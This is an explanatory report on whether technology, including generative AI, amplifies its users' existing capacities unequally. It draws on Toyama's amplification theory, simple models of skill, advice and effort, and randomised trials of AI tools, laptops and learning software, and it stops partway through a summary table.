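# Does AI amplify the capacities and intentions its users already have, and does it do so unequally?

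## The idea that technology magnifies what people already have

The amplification thesis holds that a tool's effect grows with what the user already brings to it. On this view, a person with schooling, money and contacts gains more from a computer than a person without them, and a computer does more damage when its user means harm. The opposite pattern is levelling, where weaker users gain more and the gap between users shrinks. The thesis comes from research on international development and is older than today's AI. It matters for AI because large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, put the same tool in front of very different people. These models are programs that have learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next in a passage. With further training, they answer questions, draft documents and write software in reply to ordinary sentences.

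### The village computer centre

The thesis took shape around telecentres, a simpler technology than AI. In the early 2000s governments, charities and companies set up these shared rooms in poor rural areas, above all in India. Each had a PC or two, usually online, that villagers could use, often for a fee. Backers hoped telecentres would provide distance lessons, medical advice by video and government certificates without a bribe. Kentaro Toyama, in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (2011), recalls a paper suggesting that telecentres could double village incomes, and calls to put one in each of India's 640,000 villages. There were some successes. One centre connected a farmer by video to a university expert in time to save an okra crop, and one operator tripled his income by opening computer classes. But a rural centre typically cost over $100 a month to run, and most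 could not earn that much.

Toyama, a computer scientist, helped found Microsoft's research laboratory in India and contributed to more than 50 projects there. He told Hindi (2026), in the university profile *Are we doomed by AI?*, that most of them succeeded as research but had no effect outside research. When he looked for what set the useful projects apart, he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, he found it was the organisation that carried them out.

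Telecentres seemed to follow the same rule. Kuriyan and Toyama (2007), in *Review of Research on Rural PC Kiosks*, reviewed three years of work in India, Ghana and Kenya, including surveys of 300 centres and visits to 200. They found that nearly every successful centre had an energetic, inventive operator of a kind rare in the village. These operators had often studied in a larger town and kept up contacts there. They liked tinkering with machines and were willing to subsidise the centre with income from another business, and some sold their services door to door. Weaker operators showed little initiative and expected the PC to bring in trade by itself. They complained of bad connections and absent officials, but the good operators had the same problems and worked around them. The Indian conglomerate ITC was already choosing operators for its own network by a formula that covered standing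 in the village, schooling and family support. It then held a public ceremony so that the neighbours would expect something of the person chosen.

This evidence is only suggestive. Anyone who looks back at successful operators for what they have in common will find drive and talent almost by definition. One of the review's two editors also went on to build a theory on the finding. Both editors warn that biased sampling limits what they can conclude from their numbers.

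Better comparisons come from Tamil Nadu, where the company n-Logue supported locally owned centres. Of 36 private centres that opened there between November 2001 and February 2004, 32 had closed by May 2005. Most of the 42 centres that a local charity ran in the same area stayed open. *Sustainability Failures of Rural Telecenters* (2008) found that satisfaction with n-Logue's support best explained how long a centre lasted, and was associated with staying open about a year longer. Centres with a trained owner or operator also lasted longer. *Internet Kiosks in Rural India* (Kendall and Singh, 2006) followed 74 n-Logue centres for six months of 2004 and found that location and the operator's age and caste made a difference to success, but the operator's education and gender did not.

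So the operator mattered, but schooling was a poor guide to which operators would do well. n-Logue trained its operators, which may have made up for some missing schooling. Much also depended on factors outside the individual, namely social standing and the organisation that dealt with broken connections.

### Toyama's theory

Toyama generalized from cases like these, writing that technology "multiplies human capacity in the direction of human intent". Capacity covers the skill, knowledge, money, contacts and organisation that a user already has. Intent is what the user wants to achieve, whether useful, idle or harmful.

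Toyama's theory depends on technology multiplying what people already have rather than adding a fixed benefit. A fixed benefit would help even people who had nothing, but a multiplier gives next to nothing where capacity is close to zero, and where the intention is bad, a stronger tool makes the result worse. It follows that a laptop cannot replace an absent teacher, or a database an honest official, and that technology does least in the places that most need help, which Toyama calls an irony. He offers the multiplication as a picture and does not try to estimate it, and he describes the theory as a skeleton for others to flesh out.

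He gives three mechanisms by which the better-off come out ahead: differences in access, in capacity and in motivation.

Unequal access is the familiar "digital divide". Richer people can afford to buy, run, repair and replace a device. Manufacturers therefore design for them, so hardware suits air-conditioned offices with steady power. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, yet almost all the software in use there is in European ones. People who read only a local language therefore buy no software, and producers see no reason to write any for them. Telecentres were meant to close this gap but reproduced some of it. The convenient site was usually in the busy upper-caste part of a village, which kept lower-caste customers away.

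Equal access to technology would not produce equal results, because people differ in capacity. Toyama imagines a university researcher and a very poor farmer from a remote village who are given the same computer and internet connection, and 24 hours to raise as much money as possible for a charity. The researcher would easily raise more, thanks to education, social ties, self-confidence and practice in organising. Toyama thinks such differences in capacity are perhaps the main reason technology fails to reduce inequality.

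The example is persuasive partly because of the task it uses. Fundraising depends on knowing people with money, and a computer doesn't provide those contacts. If the task were instead to find out what onions will sell for tomorrow in three nearby towns, the farmer might do about as well as the researcher, and would have far more use for the answer.

Motivation concerns what people want to do with a tool once they have it. In villages with a PC, young men mostly played games, watched films and looked at pornography. At some centres in India, Kuriyan and Toyama report, development, government, farming and health services together made up less than a tenth of all use. Many users mastered the awkward process of moving YouTube videos onto a phone, while language lessons that might have raised their incomes went unused. Toyama does not moralise about this, since well-paid office workers do not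 spend their evenings on career advice either. But he thinks habits of self-improvement are rarer among the very poor, because a child who grows up on half an acre, where pests, weather and the seed merchant decide the harvest, learns that effort changes little.

The theory also implies that technology should work when it supports people who already do the job well. Toyama's favourite example is Digital Green, a project that shows Indian farmers short films of better methods, shot nearby in their own language. In a blog post written as the Jester (2010), *Digital Green is actually People Green*, he reported pilot studies in which farmers took up new practices at seven times the usual rate, at a tenth of the cost for the same effect. He gave most of the credit to the staff of PRADAN, the charity that ran the sessions. One of its workers had spent much of two years winning the trust of the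 village that Toyama visited. Toyama sat on Digital Green's board, so he is not a neutral source. Testing the theory would also require a trial of the same films used by a weak organisation.

### Agre, Warschauer and the knowledge gap

Toyama, who did not claim to have invented the idea, took the word "amplify" from Philip Agre, who wrote about the internet and politics in 1998 and 2002. Agre objected to asking what the internet does to democracy, because the question presupposes that the effect runs in the same direction everywhere. In his view, "the Internet changes nothing on its own, but it can amplify existing forces". Most of the people who gained a political voice from it were already active in politics.

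Mark Warschauer found something similar in schools, in the United States and abroad. Computers improved teaching in well-run schools with strong teachers, and had no effect or a harmful one in schools that struggled with the basics. In a 1970 study of the mass media, the oldest of the three sources, Phillip Tichenor and colleagues found that better-off people absorbed more of what newspapers and broadcasters put out, which they called the knowledge gap. Educated people learn new facts more easily, have more background knowledge to connect them to, spend time with other informed people, and seek out information.

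Toyama groups these claims together, but they differ in strength, so evidence for one does not necessarily support the others. Under the knowledge gap, everyone may learn something, but the educated learn more. In the weak schools Warschauer describes, some pupils gain nothing or end up worse off. Agre's point is about direction and has little bearing on who ends up ahead.

### The exchange in Boston Review

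In late 2010 the magazine *Boston Review* published a version of Toyama's argument for general readers, with responses from eight critics and sympathisers. The most searching response came from the political scientist Archon Fung, who accepted that technology amplifies motives and abilities but argued that neither can be understood apart from particular technologies. To show that ability depends on the technology, he noted that his three-year-old son could easily find and play his favourite game on an iPhone. Motives depend on it too, he argued, because people often learn what they want from a tool only by having it. Those who brought mobile phones to Nigeria probably did not guess that sharing market prices would be one of the main benefits.

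If Fung is right, a person's capacity depends on the tool, so a change in design can change who is able to use it. A toddler who cannot use a machine that takes typed commands can easily use a touchscreen.

Fung also objected on practical grounds that if engineers can bias a tool towards the rich, they can bias one towards the poor, and he called for "affirmative-action engineering" to do so. He pointed to Ushahidi, a platform that maps reports from the public, which activists first used to track election violence in Kenya. He also mentioned Indian and Brazilian sites for reporting problems with public services that the poor depend on more than the rich do.

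In *Kentaro Toyama Responds*, Toyama answered the practical objection by arguing that powerful technologies serve many purposes, and that the rich, skilled and well connected will always make better use of them. He thought the idea of supporting public services was more promising, but argued that a complaints website achieves nothing if the government has neither the will nor the budget to act on the complaints. His first argument works well for general-purpose tools such as a PC, but has less force for a tool that does one job which only poor people need done.

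He did not directly answer the claim about motives and abilities. His closest response was a remark on M-PESA, a service for sending money by mobile phone. He argued that it succeeded because it amplified an existing custom of sending money home to the village, and that expecting technology to create an intention is "wishful thinking". This contradicts Fung but does not address his examples, so the objection still stands.

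### Whose intention?

Toyama says little about harmful intentions in his three mechanisms, where the problem is mostly idleness, but he discusses them more fully on his blog. A reader, Satyajit Nath, had suggested that technology can also weaken bad intentions, as when computerised booking on the Indian railways ended the bribes that clerks took for seats. Toyama, writing as the Jester, replied that the railway ministry wanted a fair system and had power over its clerks, so the computer amplified the stronger side. Some corruption still continued in another form, because certain travel agents could charge an extra fee for a seat on a train that the public system showed as full.

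In Bangalore, by contrast, a charity persuaded the city government to install a financial tracking system that the public could read. The charity used it for a couple of months to find irregularities in the budget and get them fixed, and then the government switched the system off.

Another reader, Pedro Ferreira, asked in a comment on the Jester's *Boston Review* post how anyone can know which intention a tool will magnify, since every system contains several in conflict. Someone could infer that the ministry meant well because the railway system worked, and that the city did not because the Bangalore system failed, but then no result could prove the explanation wrong. A fair test has to establish, before the tool arrives, what people can do and what they want.

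For capacity, at least, the standard way to do that is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the tool and who carries on without it in the control group. Because the two groups differ only by chance at the start, researchers can attribute a later difference to the tool if it is larger than chance alone would produce. To look for amplification, they also record how well each person did beforehand, called baseline performance, and compare the gains of weak and strong starters. Trials use different tests and scales, so researchers often express effects in standard deviations, a unit for how widely scores are spread. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a gain of one standard deviation moves a person from the middle of the group to above about 84 per cent of it.

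Toyama cited trials of this kind that the economist Leigh Linden ran in Indian and Colombian schools. In Toyama's summary, computers helped when they supplemented a teacher, hurt when they replaced one, and did little when a government handed them out on a large scale. These results support the claim that technology cannot substitute for missing capacity, but they leave open whether stronger pupils gained more than weaker ones.

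### Toyama on AI

Since 2023, Toyama has applied to AI what he called the "Law of Amplification" in his 2015 book *Geek Heresy*. In his contribution to *AI in Arts and Entertainment*, a debate with Abramovitch, Hervey and colleagues, he wrote that ChatGPT helps honest writers brainstorm and bad students cheat, and that face recognition helps responsible police forces catch suspects but leads sloppy ones to arrest innocent people. He looks for remedies in law, culture and social norms because he thinks the trouble lies in the human forces behind the tool. More recently he has worried about capacity itself, telling Hindi that people lose something when they let ChatGPT write first drafts they ought to write themselves. The 2011 theory doesn't account for this loss, because it defines capacity as what a user has before the tool arrives.

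A second passage in the 2023 text fits the older theory even less well. Toyama predicts that AI will replace illustrators, because no company will pay a salary for work it can get for $20 a month, and he expects the same for programmers, scientists and writers. But a company that replaces its illustrators with AI has no drawing skill for the AI to amplify. The AI supplies the skill, a substitution Toyama ruled out in 2011. He could reply that AI amplifies the employer's money and the employer's wish to save it, and that may well be right as an account of who holds power. But he would be conceding a good deal about the task itself, since a user with no skill may then get a picture as good as a trained illustrator gets.

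## Four ways a tool can change the gap between users

A tool that multiplies users' skill changes the gap between them differently from a tool that replaces it, so it helps to define unequal amplification before asking whether AI causes it.

Suppose two people score 10 and 40 points on a task without a tool. The gap is 30 points, and the stronger person's score is four times the weaker person's. A tool could change those scores in at least four ways.

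| What the tool does | Weaker user | Stronger user | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 10 | 40 | 30 | 4 |
| Fixed gain: adds 20 for everyone | 30 | 60 | 30 | 2 |
| Common multiplier: doubles every score | 20 | 80 | 60 | 4 |
| Replacement: does the task at 50 for anyone | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| Rising multiplier: 1.5 for the weaker user, 3 for the stronger | 15 | 120 | 105 | 8 |

Whether a fixed gain or a doubling appears to change the gap depends on whether gains are measured in points or percentages. Adding 20 points triples the weaker score but raises the stronger one by only half, so a fixed gain looks levelling in percentages even though the gap in points is unchanged. Doubling gives both users the same percentage gain but makes the gap in points twice as wide. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) notes that trials commonly compare plain differences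 in output, while measures such as the Gini coefficient scale the difference by the total. For replacement and the rising multiplier, the conclusion is the same in either unit.

This matters for Toyama's 2011 claim that technology helps the rich get "proportionately richer". If he meant that they gain in proportion to what they have, a common multiplier is enough, and the gap in money grows while the ratio stays the same. If he meant that their wealth grows by a larger percentage, which is the more natural reading, the multiplier must be higher for the rich. His three mechanisms could make it higher, since a person with no access to the tool has a multiplier of 1, and a person who uses it only for games may not have much more. But neither multiplication alone nor a trial in which more able users gain more points is enough to establish the stronger claim.

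### Cranes and hammers

*Equalizer or amplifier?* (Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with older machines. A weak person and a strong person lift very different weights with their bare hands, but much the same weight with a crane. A hammer or a sword widens the gap between them, because the stronger person can swing it faster and for longer. In this report's terms, the crane is a replacement and the hammer is a multiplier, probably a rising one.

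They put the lever in the same class as the crane, which is doubtful. A lever multiplies the user's force by a fixed factor, so the stronger person's lead in kilograms grows. It can still let both people move a particular boulder, if the weaker person's multiplied force is enough.

One technology can also widen one gap between people while narrowing another. Bigoni and colleagues describe a study of three generations in Britain, the oldest born in 1940–1954 and the youngest in 1970–1984. As computers spread, the productivity of college graduates rose relative to that of people who had stopped at high school. Within each level of education, however, people with high cognitive ability lost some of their lead over people with low ability. The cause is uncertain, because these generations differed in much besides computers and the sample covered only white people born in the UK. Still, the example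 shows why a claim about "the gap" should specify which groups are being compared.

In some experiments, generative AI acts much like a crane. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment, AI raised everyone's performance, but it helped participants with less education more. Participants who relied heavily on it did well even when they engaged little with the task. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) reports a similar pattern in cover letters, where a writing tool was less helpful to workers who already tailored their letters well than to those who had struggled to.

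### When the tool does only part of the job

Few jobs consist of one task, and a tool that replaces one part of a job can both narrow and widen the gap between users as it improves. Benzell and Myers model this with workers who hand a task to the tool whenever it does the task better than they do. In the simplest version, a job has two tasks, and output is the square root of the product of the worker's skills at them. A worker with a skill of 10 at both tasks produces 10, and one with a skill of 40 at both produces 40.

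If a tool can do the first task at a level of 20, only the weaker worker uses it, and that worker's output rises to 14. With the tool at 40, the weaker worker produces 20, and the gap has shrunk from 30 points to 20. Above 40, the stronger worker uses the tool too, and the gap grows because better performance on the first task makes the difference in the second count for more. The two workers produce 30 and 60 with the tool at 90, and 40 and 80 with it at 160, a wider gap than they started with. The ratio of their outputs, however, falls from 4 to 2 by the time the tool reaches 40 and stays there.

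The result changes if people who are good at one task tend to be bad at the other. Suppose a shopkeeper scores 160 at selling and 10 at accounts, and a colleague scores 5 and 20. Their outputs are again 40 and 10. An accounting tool at level 20 raises the shopkeeper's output to about 57 but doesn't help the colleague, who is already at that level, so the gap widens from the start.

Benzell and Myers expect people who are good at one kind of mental work to tend to be good at others. In American survey data, they found a correlation of 0.61 between people's maths and verbal test scores, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was not negative in any industry or occupation. They suggest that this helps explain why seven of the ten studies they list found a narrower gap with AI, while three, including a trial with Kenyan entrepreneurs, found a wider one. Their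 explanation also depends on the tool being better than the weak workers but not better than the best, which they thought was usually the case in October 2025. Their model predicts that the gap in output will start to grow again where AI has since overtaken the best workers at part of a job.

But two broad test scores are only a rough measure of skill at the different tasks within one job. Benzell and Myers themselves show that if firms hire people of similar overall ability, skills can be negatively related within a firm even when they are positively related across the country, because a colleague who is worse at selling but equally productive must be better at something else.

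### Taking good and bad advice

The model also assumes that workers know when the tool is better than they are. Benzell and Myers concede this is a strong assumption, because in some experiments people did worse with AI than without it. Much of what a chatbot produces is in effect advice that the user can follow or ignore, so the gain depends on judgement of output, the ability to tell good advice from bad.

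A small model shows how much depends on it. Let a share g of the advice be good and the rest bad. Following a piece of good advice is worth 10 points, following a bad piece costs 10, and ignoring advice changes nothing. If the user follows good advice with probability p and bad advice with probability q, the average gain per piece is:

gain = 10gp − 10(1 − g)q

Suppose users gain 10 points for following a piece of good advice and lose 10 for following a piece of bad advice. A poor judge follows 60% of the good advice and 70% of the bad, while a good judge follows 80% of the good and 30% of the bad. When half the advice is good, the poor judge loses an average of 0.5 points per piece of advice and the good judge gains 2.5. When 95% is good, they gain 5.35 and 7.45 respectively. The good judge benefits once more than about 27% of the advice is good, but the poor judge benefits only above about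 54%, so between those levels the tool helps the good judge and harms the poor one.

Better advice narrows the difference but does not remove it. Even if all the advice were good, the poor judge would still ignore 40% of it and so gain 6 points, while the good judge would gain 8. People may ignore good advice in practice too. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) cites a finding by Bouacida and colleagues that lower-skilled people often fail to heed the advice they receive, because they are overconfident or simply prefer their own way.

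So far the model has given good advice the same value for both users, which favours amplification. But an expert often knows the answer already, so suppose that good advice is worth only 4 points to the good judge, while bad advice still loses them 10. If half the advice is good, the good judge gains 0.1 points and the poor judge loses 0.5. If 95% is good, the good judge gains 2.89 and the poor judge gains 5.35. As its advice improves, the tool therefore switches from amplifying to levelling when about 59% of the advice is good.

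Judgement also takes time. Bigoni and colleagues expect AI to favour high-ability users when time is short, because asking the right question and checking the answer are demanding. With no time limit, they expect AI to let other users catch up. They offer this as a hunch for future experiments to test.

### How hard people try

People can respond to a tool by working less. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models that choice. In the model, a person's input to a task is their own effort plus a contribution from skill and AI together. Output rises with input, but with diminishing returns, and the person weighs output against the effort it takes. If the AI always works, it replaces some of that effort and output never falls. Output can fall when the AI sometimes fails and the user must decide how hard to work without being sure whether it has.

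Their simplest example fits the two users from the start of this section. A finished task is worth 100 points. Skill contributes 10 points for the weaker user and 40 for the stronger one, and effort makes up the rest. Each point of effort subtracts 0.3 points from what the user gains, so without AI, both find it worthwhile to finish. The AI does the whole task 80% of the time and contributes nothing otherwise. The weaker user cannot tell whether it has failed. Because effort is useful only in the 20% of cases where the AI fails, each point of effort adds 0.2 points on average, which is less than the 0.3 it subtracts. The weaker user therefore stops trying, and their average output drops from 100 to 82. The stronger user can spot every failure, works only when there is one, and still finishes every time.

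The weaker user's choice is reasonable, because it saves effort worth 27 points and loses only 18 points of output. An employer who pays for the finished work, or a patient who depends on it, may disagree.

In this example, a more reliable tool can lower average output. At 69% reliability, the weaker user would still do the work and finish every time. At 71%, the effort is no longer worthwhile, and average output falls to 74. The advice model has no such drop, because its users keep judging each piece of advice the same way however good the tool becomes.

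Aouad and colleagues then let skill grow with effort and fade at a steady rate. The stronger user still puts in 12 points of effort on average and the weaker user none, whereas without AI the weaker user worked harder. Over time a population can split into a skilled group and an unskilled group with few people in between. No split occurs in the model if everyone is equally good at checking the output. The proof assumes one simple output function and suitable rates of forgetting, and it shows only that a split can happen, not that one has. Aouad and colleagues also describe an earlier model by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in which better AI first narrows the gap by reducing differences in raw skill, then widens it as differences in judgement come to matter more.

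### Counting successes instead of points

A difficult project, such as building a working device, is a threshold outcome, meaning that it either succeeds completely or fails. The number of successes depends on how many people try as well as on how skilled they are.

Suppose 10,000 novices, 1,000 trained people and 10 experts each attempt the same project. Their chances of success are 0.01%, 1% and 50%, respectively. One tool triples everyone's chance, up to 100%. Another adds one percentage point to everyone's chance. The table shows the expected number of successes.

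| Group | No tool | Chance tripled | One point added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 novices | 1 | 3 | 101 |
| 1,000 trained people | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 10 experts | 5 | 10 | 5.1 |
| Total | 16 | 43 | 126.1 |

When the tool triples everyone's chance of success, each expert gains 50 percentage points, far more than anyone else, but experts account for only 5 of the 27 extra successes, while trained people account for 20. When the tool instead adds one percentage point to everyone's chance, novices account for 100 of the 110 extra successes, although each novice is still unlikely to succeed. The users who gain most individually therefore may not account for most of the extra successes. For a harmful project, where the extra successes come from usually matters more than who gains most.

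Which tool better represents AI depends partly on how many steps the project has. Suppose ten independent steps must all go right. A novice who manages each step 40% of the time finishes about 0.01% of the time, someone at 63% per step finishes about 1% of the time, and an expert at 93% finishes nearly half the time. A tool that adds five percentage points at every step raises these chances to about 0.03%, 2% and 82%. The novice's chance of finishing roughly triples but is still far below 1%, while the expert's rises by about 33 percentage points. To gain one percentage point overall, the novice would have to go from 40% to about 63% on every step, which looks like the tool would be taking over much of the work rather than giving a helpful hint.

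### Ceilings, luck and choice

Even a real change in the gap is easy to misread, for example when the test has a maximum score. If the users of the doubling tool at the start of this section took a test capped at 45 points, they would score 20 and 45 instead of 20 and 80. The gap would appear to shrink from 30 points to 25, so amplification would look like levelling.

*What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) examines a real case of crowding at the top. In spring 2026, Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, gave a take-home midterm and then a supervised final. Among the 59 students who took both, the average fell from 95.7 out of 100 to 48.8, a drop Serrano blamed on AI. Twenty-three of them had perfect midterm scores, so the midterm could not show any difference in ability between them.

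The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.06, whereas Topaz and Bahl calculated that explanations without cheating would give roughly 0.4 to 0.7. A study of about 2,000 students, done before modern chatbots, found a correlation of 0.59 between unsupervised and supervised work. A tool that does the exam for anyone would lower the correlation like this, but so would a final that tested different material. Topaz and Bahl conclude that the scores are not enough to determine which happened or to identify any student who cheated.

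Luck in the first measurement causes a different error, regression to the mean. If the people who scored 10 and 40 are equally able, both worth 25, and one had a bad day and the other a good one, both will score about 25 on average on a second test. The "weak" user will have gained 15 points and the "strong" user will have lost 15, even if the tool they received in between was useless. Any study that sorts people by a single noisy score and then measures how they change will find some levelling of this kind. To correct for it, a study can compare weak starters who got the tool with weak starters who did not, and do the same for strong starters.

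The hardest problem is that people choose whether to use a tool. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, against 3.86 for those who had not asked. The help may have reduced their learning, or people who were struggling may have been more likely to ask for it. The comparison between assigned conditions is more informative. Speed rose by 1.95 items a minute with no AI available and by 1.32 with cheap AI. The smaller gain is consistent with AI help reducing learning, but the difference was not statistically significant.

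A tool can also look better than it is when people choose whether to use it. Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 players on the chess site Lichess, where anyone can have a very strong chess program analyse a finished game for free. Chess suits the question because even the best players have a lot of room to improve. Players who had the program analyse their losses seemed to improve, but the benefit disappeared once Riedl and Bogert adjusted for motivation, apparently because the more motivated players would have improved anyway.

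That adjustment is open to question because it relies partly on whether a player had used the feature before, as a sign of knowing it existed, and keen players may choose to try it sooner. The study also found that skilled players gained more per analysed game, which Bigoni and colleagues cite as evidence that AI can amplify. But Riedl and Bogert estimated that difference without correcting for motivation, so it describes how the gap changed among players who chose whether to use the feature and does not isolate the program's effect.

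Random assignment normally solves this problem, but participants' choices can still affect the results. In August 2025, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, began a trial in which experienced programmers listed their upcoming tasks and were randomly assigned which ones they could do with AI. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. In the new trial, programmers who returned from the first took an estimated 18% less time with AI and newcomers took 4% less, though both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

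By then some programmers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left out tasks they did not want to do without it. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI, and METR thinks its estimates of the speed-up are probably too low. These omissions could distort the measured gap between users as well as the average, because the keenest adopters are the most likely to stay away.

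## Field evidence on capacity: schools, markets and broadband

If technology multiplies capacity, people who start with more should gain more from it, and it should do little for people with almost none. School trials are a good way to test this because researchers can assess every pupil before the computers arrive. Evidence from fish markets and labour markets is less clear-cut, but it covers money, credit and contacts, which school tests do not measure.

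### Laptops on their own

One Laptop per Child, a programme that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offered governments a cheap, sturdy laptop for every schoolchild. Its backers announced a price of $100, but governments paid about $200. Peru took 902,000 laptops, more than any other country. They came with 39 applications and about 200 e-books, but the schools had almost no internet access.

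In *Technology and Child Development*, Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues (2017) report a randomised trial of a laptop programme in 318 rural primary schools. After 15 months, the schools in the programme had more than one computer per pupil, and pupils used them a good deal in class and at home, but their maths and language scores were no better than in the control schools. The paper's online appendix shows that pupils in schools with low earlier test results used the laptops about as often and as well as pupils in schools with high ones. In the weaker schools, 48% of pupils had started the laptop at least four times in the past week, against 46% in the stronger schools. When asked to operate it, pupils in the weaker schools got 65% of answers right, against 66% in the stronger schools.

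Fifteen months may be too short for teachers to work out what a new tool is good for. In *Laptops in the Long Run*, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025) followed another 531 rural schools for ten years, 296 of them chosen at random for the programme. They found no significant effect on test performance, on finishing primary or secondary school, or on going to university. In an earlier version, *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024), the data from all years of second-grade exams rule out an average gain above 0.05 standard deviations in maths or 0.03 in reading. The control schools later received some laptops, about 0.4 per pupil by 2019, which would dilute any effect, but they had almost none in the first two years.

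A survey of 140 of these schools in 2013 suggests why the laptops had so little effect. Pupils had become much better at using the laptop itself, by about 0.4 standard deviations, but not at reasoning tests. Teachers in the laptop schools were far more likely to have had training, yet their digital skills were no better than other teachers'. They used computers in class for 4.5 hours a week, only 0.8 hours more than teachers in control schools.

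The 2024 version contains a hint that poorer children fared worse under the programme. The extra use of laptops for entertainment came mainly from poorer households, and the delays in finishing primary school were larger among children whose caregivers had little education. Toyama's argument about motivation would predict this. But the overall delay was no longer significant once Cueto and colleagues corrected for the number of outcomes they tested, and their 2025 version reports no significant effect on completion. The remaining effect is a fall of one percentage point in the share of pupils moving up a grade each year. VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025), a summary by the researchers, describes this fall as only just significant at the 10% level after a similar correction.

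The evidence from Peru therefore supports the claim that hardware cannot replace teaching. It is much weaker evidence on whether strong pupils gain more than weak ones, because hardly anyone's schoolwork improved.

### What the computer takes the place of

Toyama cited Leigh Linden's school trials in support of his theory, but their results for weak pupils count against it. In *Complement or Substitute?*, Linden (2008) tested a computer programme that let pupils practise material their class had already covered. The pupils were second and third graders in Gyan Shala, a charity's network of schools for low-income families in the Indian state of Gujarat. According to J-PAL's summary of the study, pupils in 23 schools spent an hour a day on the computer instead of in ordinary lessons, while in another 37 schools a year-long programme gave pupils the same hour after school, on top of their lessons.

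The pupils who missed lessons scored 0.57 standard deviations lower in maths than the control group, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 28th percentile. The loss affected pupils of every kind. The pupils who used the program after school gained 0.28 standard deviations on average. The weakest and the oldest of them gained between 0.4 and 0.69, but most improved so little that chance could account for it.

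J-PAL attributes this to the program's purpose, which was to review old material. Review is useful to pupils who did not understand the material the first time, but dull for those who did. The after-school pupils also got an extra hour of practice every day, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the computer from the effect of the extra time. Still, strong pupils got the extra hour too, and they should have gained more than weak pupils if the program multiplied existing ability.

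In *Computer-assisted learning* (2011), Banerjee, Duflo and Linden found a milder version of the same pattern in Vadodara, a city in Gujarat. The state government had donated four computers to each municipal primary school, and a charity used them to run sessions where fourth-grade pupils shared machines and played maths games. In its first year the programme raised maths scores by 0.37 standard deviations. Pupils at every level improved, and the lowest scorers improved slightly more. The games covered first- to third-grade maths, so they suited children who had fallen behind.

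In *Which Students Benefit from Computer-Based Individualized Instruction?*, De Barros and Ganimian point out that Linden's trials used the same software that had worked well in ordinary public schools. They think the results differed because of the quality of the teaching pupils would otherwise have had. Gyan Shala was a well-run network, so pupils learned more from an hour of its teaching than from an hour of software.

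This doesn't fit well with the idea that technology helps least in the places that most need help. Even a mediocre tool can be an improvement where the alternative is bad, though it can do harm where the alternative is good. Mark Warschauer observed that computers helped in strong schools and not in weak ones. That may well be true of the schools he studied, where teachers had to work out for themselves how to use the computers, but in Gujarat the software came with a set task and someone to run the sessions.

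### Software that finds the pupil's level

A more advanced program, Mindspark, gives each pupil a short diagnostic test and then chooses exercises to match. It adjusts the difficulty as the pupil answers and uses patterns in past mistakes to identify what a pupil has misunderstood. The Indian company Educational Initiatives developed it over about ten years.

Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2017), in *Disrupting Education?*, tested learning software on 619 pupils from public middle schools in Delhi. A lottery gave about half of them free places at after-school centres, which were open six days a week. Each session had 45 minutes on the software and 45 minutes with a teaching assistant in a group of 12 to 15. In the published version, lottery winners were 0.37 standard deviations ahead of the other pupils in maths and 0.23 ahead in Hindi after four and a half months. Those averages include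 winners who rarely or never came, and attendance was only 58%.

In diagnostic tests, the average sixth-grader in these schools was about two and a half grades behind in maths, and the average ninth-grader four and a half. Pupils within a single grade were spread over five or six grade levels. A lesson taught from the official textbook was too hard for most of them.

Weak and strong pupils gained about the same number of points from Mindspark, as did richer and poorer ones. In the control group, the weakest third made no detectable progress, while the strongest third improved. Weak pupils therefore gained far more relative to what they would have learned without the program. But because the boost was about equal, the gap between weak and strong pupils kept growing at about the same pace as before. The results rule out a common multiplier on what pupils were already learning, because a multiplier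 would have given the weakest almost no gain.

The wrong test would also have missed the gain in maths. Mindspark mostly taught pupils maths from below their grade, and they improved only on questions at that level. On the school's own end-of-year exams, lottery winners did better in Hindi, where much of the material had been at grade level, but not significantly better in maths. For example, a seventh-grader who moves from third-grade to fourth-grade arithmetic has learned a lot but may still fail the seventh-grade exam.

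The trial could not separate the effect of the software from that of the teaching assistant or the additional hours. Muralidharan and colleagues nevertheless credit the software, because a separate trial of after-school tutoring in Delhi, with pupils of similar age and longer sessions but without the software, found no effect. Their own trial also included only families who had applied for a place, which left out the pupils with the least interest in extra maths. It therefore provides little evidence about Toyama's third mechanism, motivation.

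De Barros and Ganimian tested more precisely why weak pupils benefit. They gave Mindspark to 1,528 pupils in grades 6 to 8 at 15 public schools in Rajasthan. Half got the normal version, and the other half got a version locked to the grade they were enrolled in. A pupil who struggled with fractions on the locked version got more practice with fractions, whereas the normal version could go back to the basic number sense that fractions depend on.

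After nine months, pupils with the normal version were 0.05 standard deviations ahead in maths, which was not statistically significant. But pupils who had started in the bottom quarter of their grade gained 0.22 standard deviations from it. Given the overall average, the other three quarters gained roughly nothing on average, which makes sense because grade-level exercises already suited many of them.

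The result for weak pupils is less secure than the size of the sample suggests. It is significant only at the 10% level after correcting for the number of comparisons, and 29% of the pupils missed the final test. The typical pupil used the software for just 329 minutes in nine months, about as much as a Delhi pupil would get in seven visits to a centre. An effect of 0.22 is surprisingly large for so little practice, so chance may have inflated it. But these schools select pupils by an entrance exam, and the benefit might be bigger in ordinary schools, where more pupils are far behind.

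The trials compare their tools with different alternatives, which matters as much as the tools themselves. In the table, SD stands for standard deviations.

| Trial | Pupils with the tool | Control group | Average effect in maths | Effect on weak starters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cristia and colleagues, Peru | Own laptop | Few computers | None detected | None detected in weaker schools |
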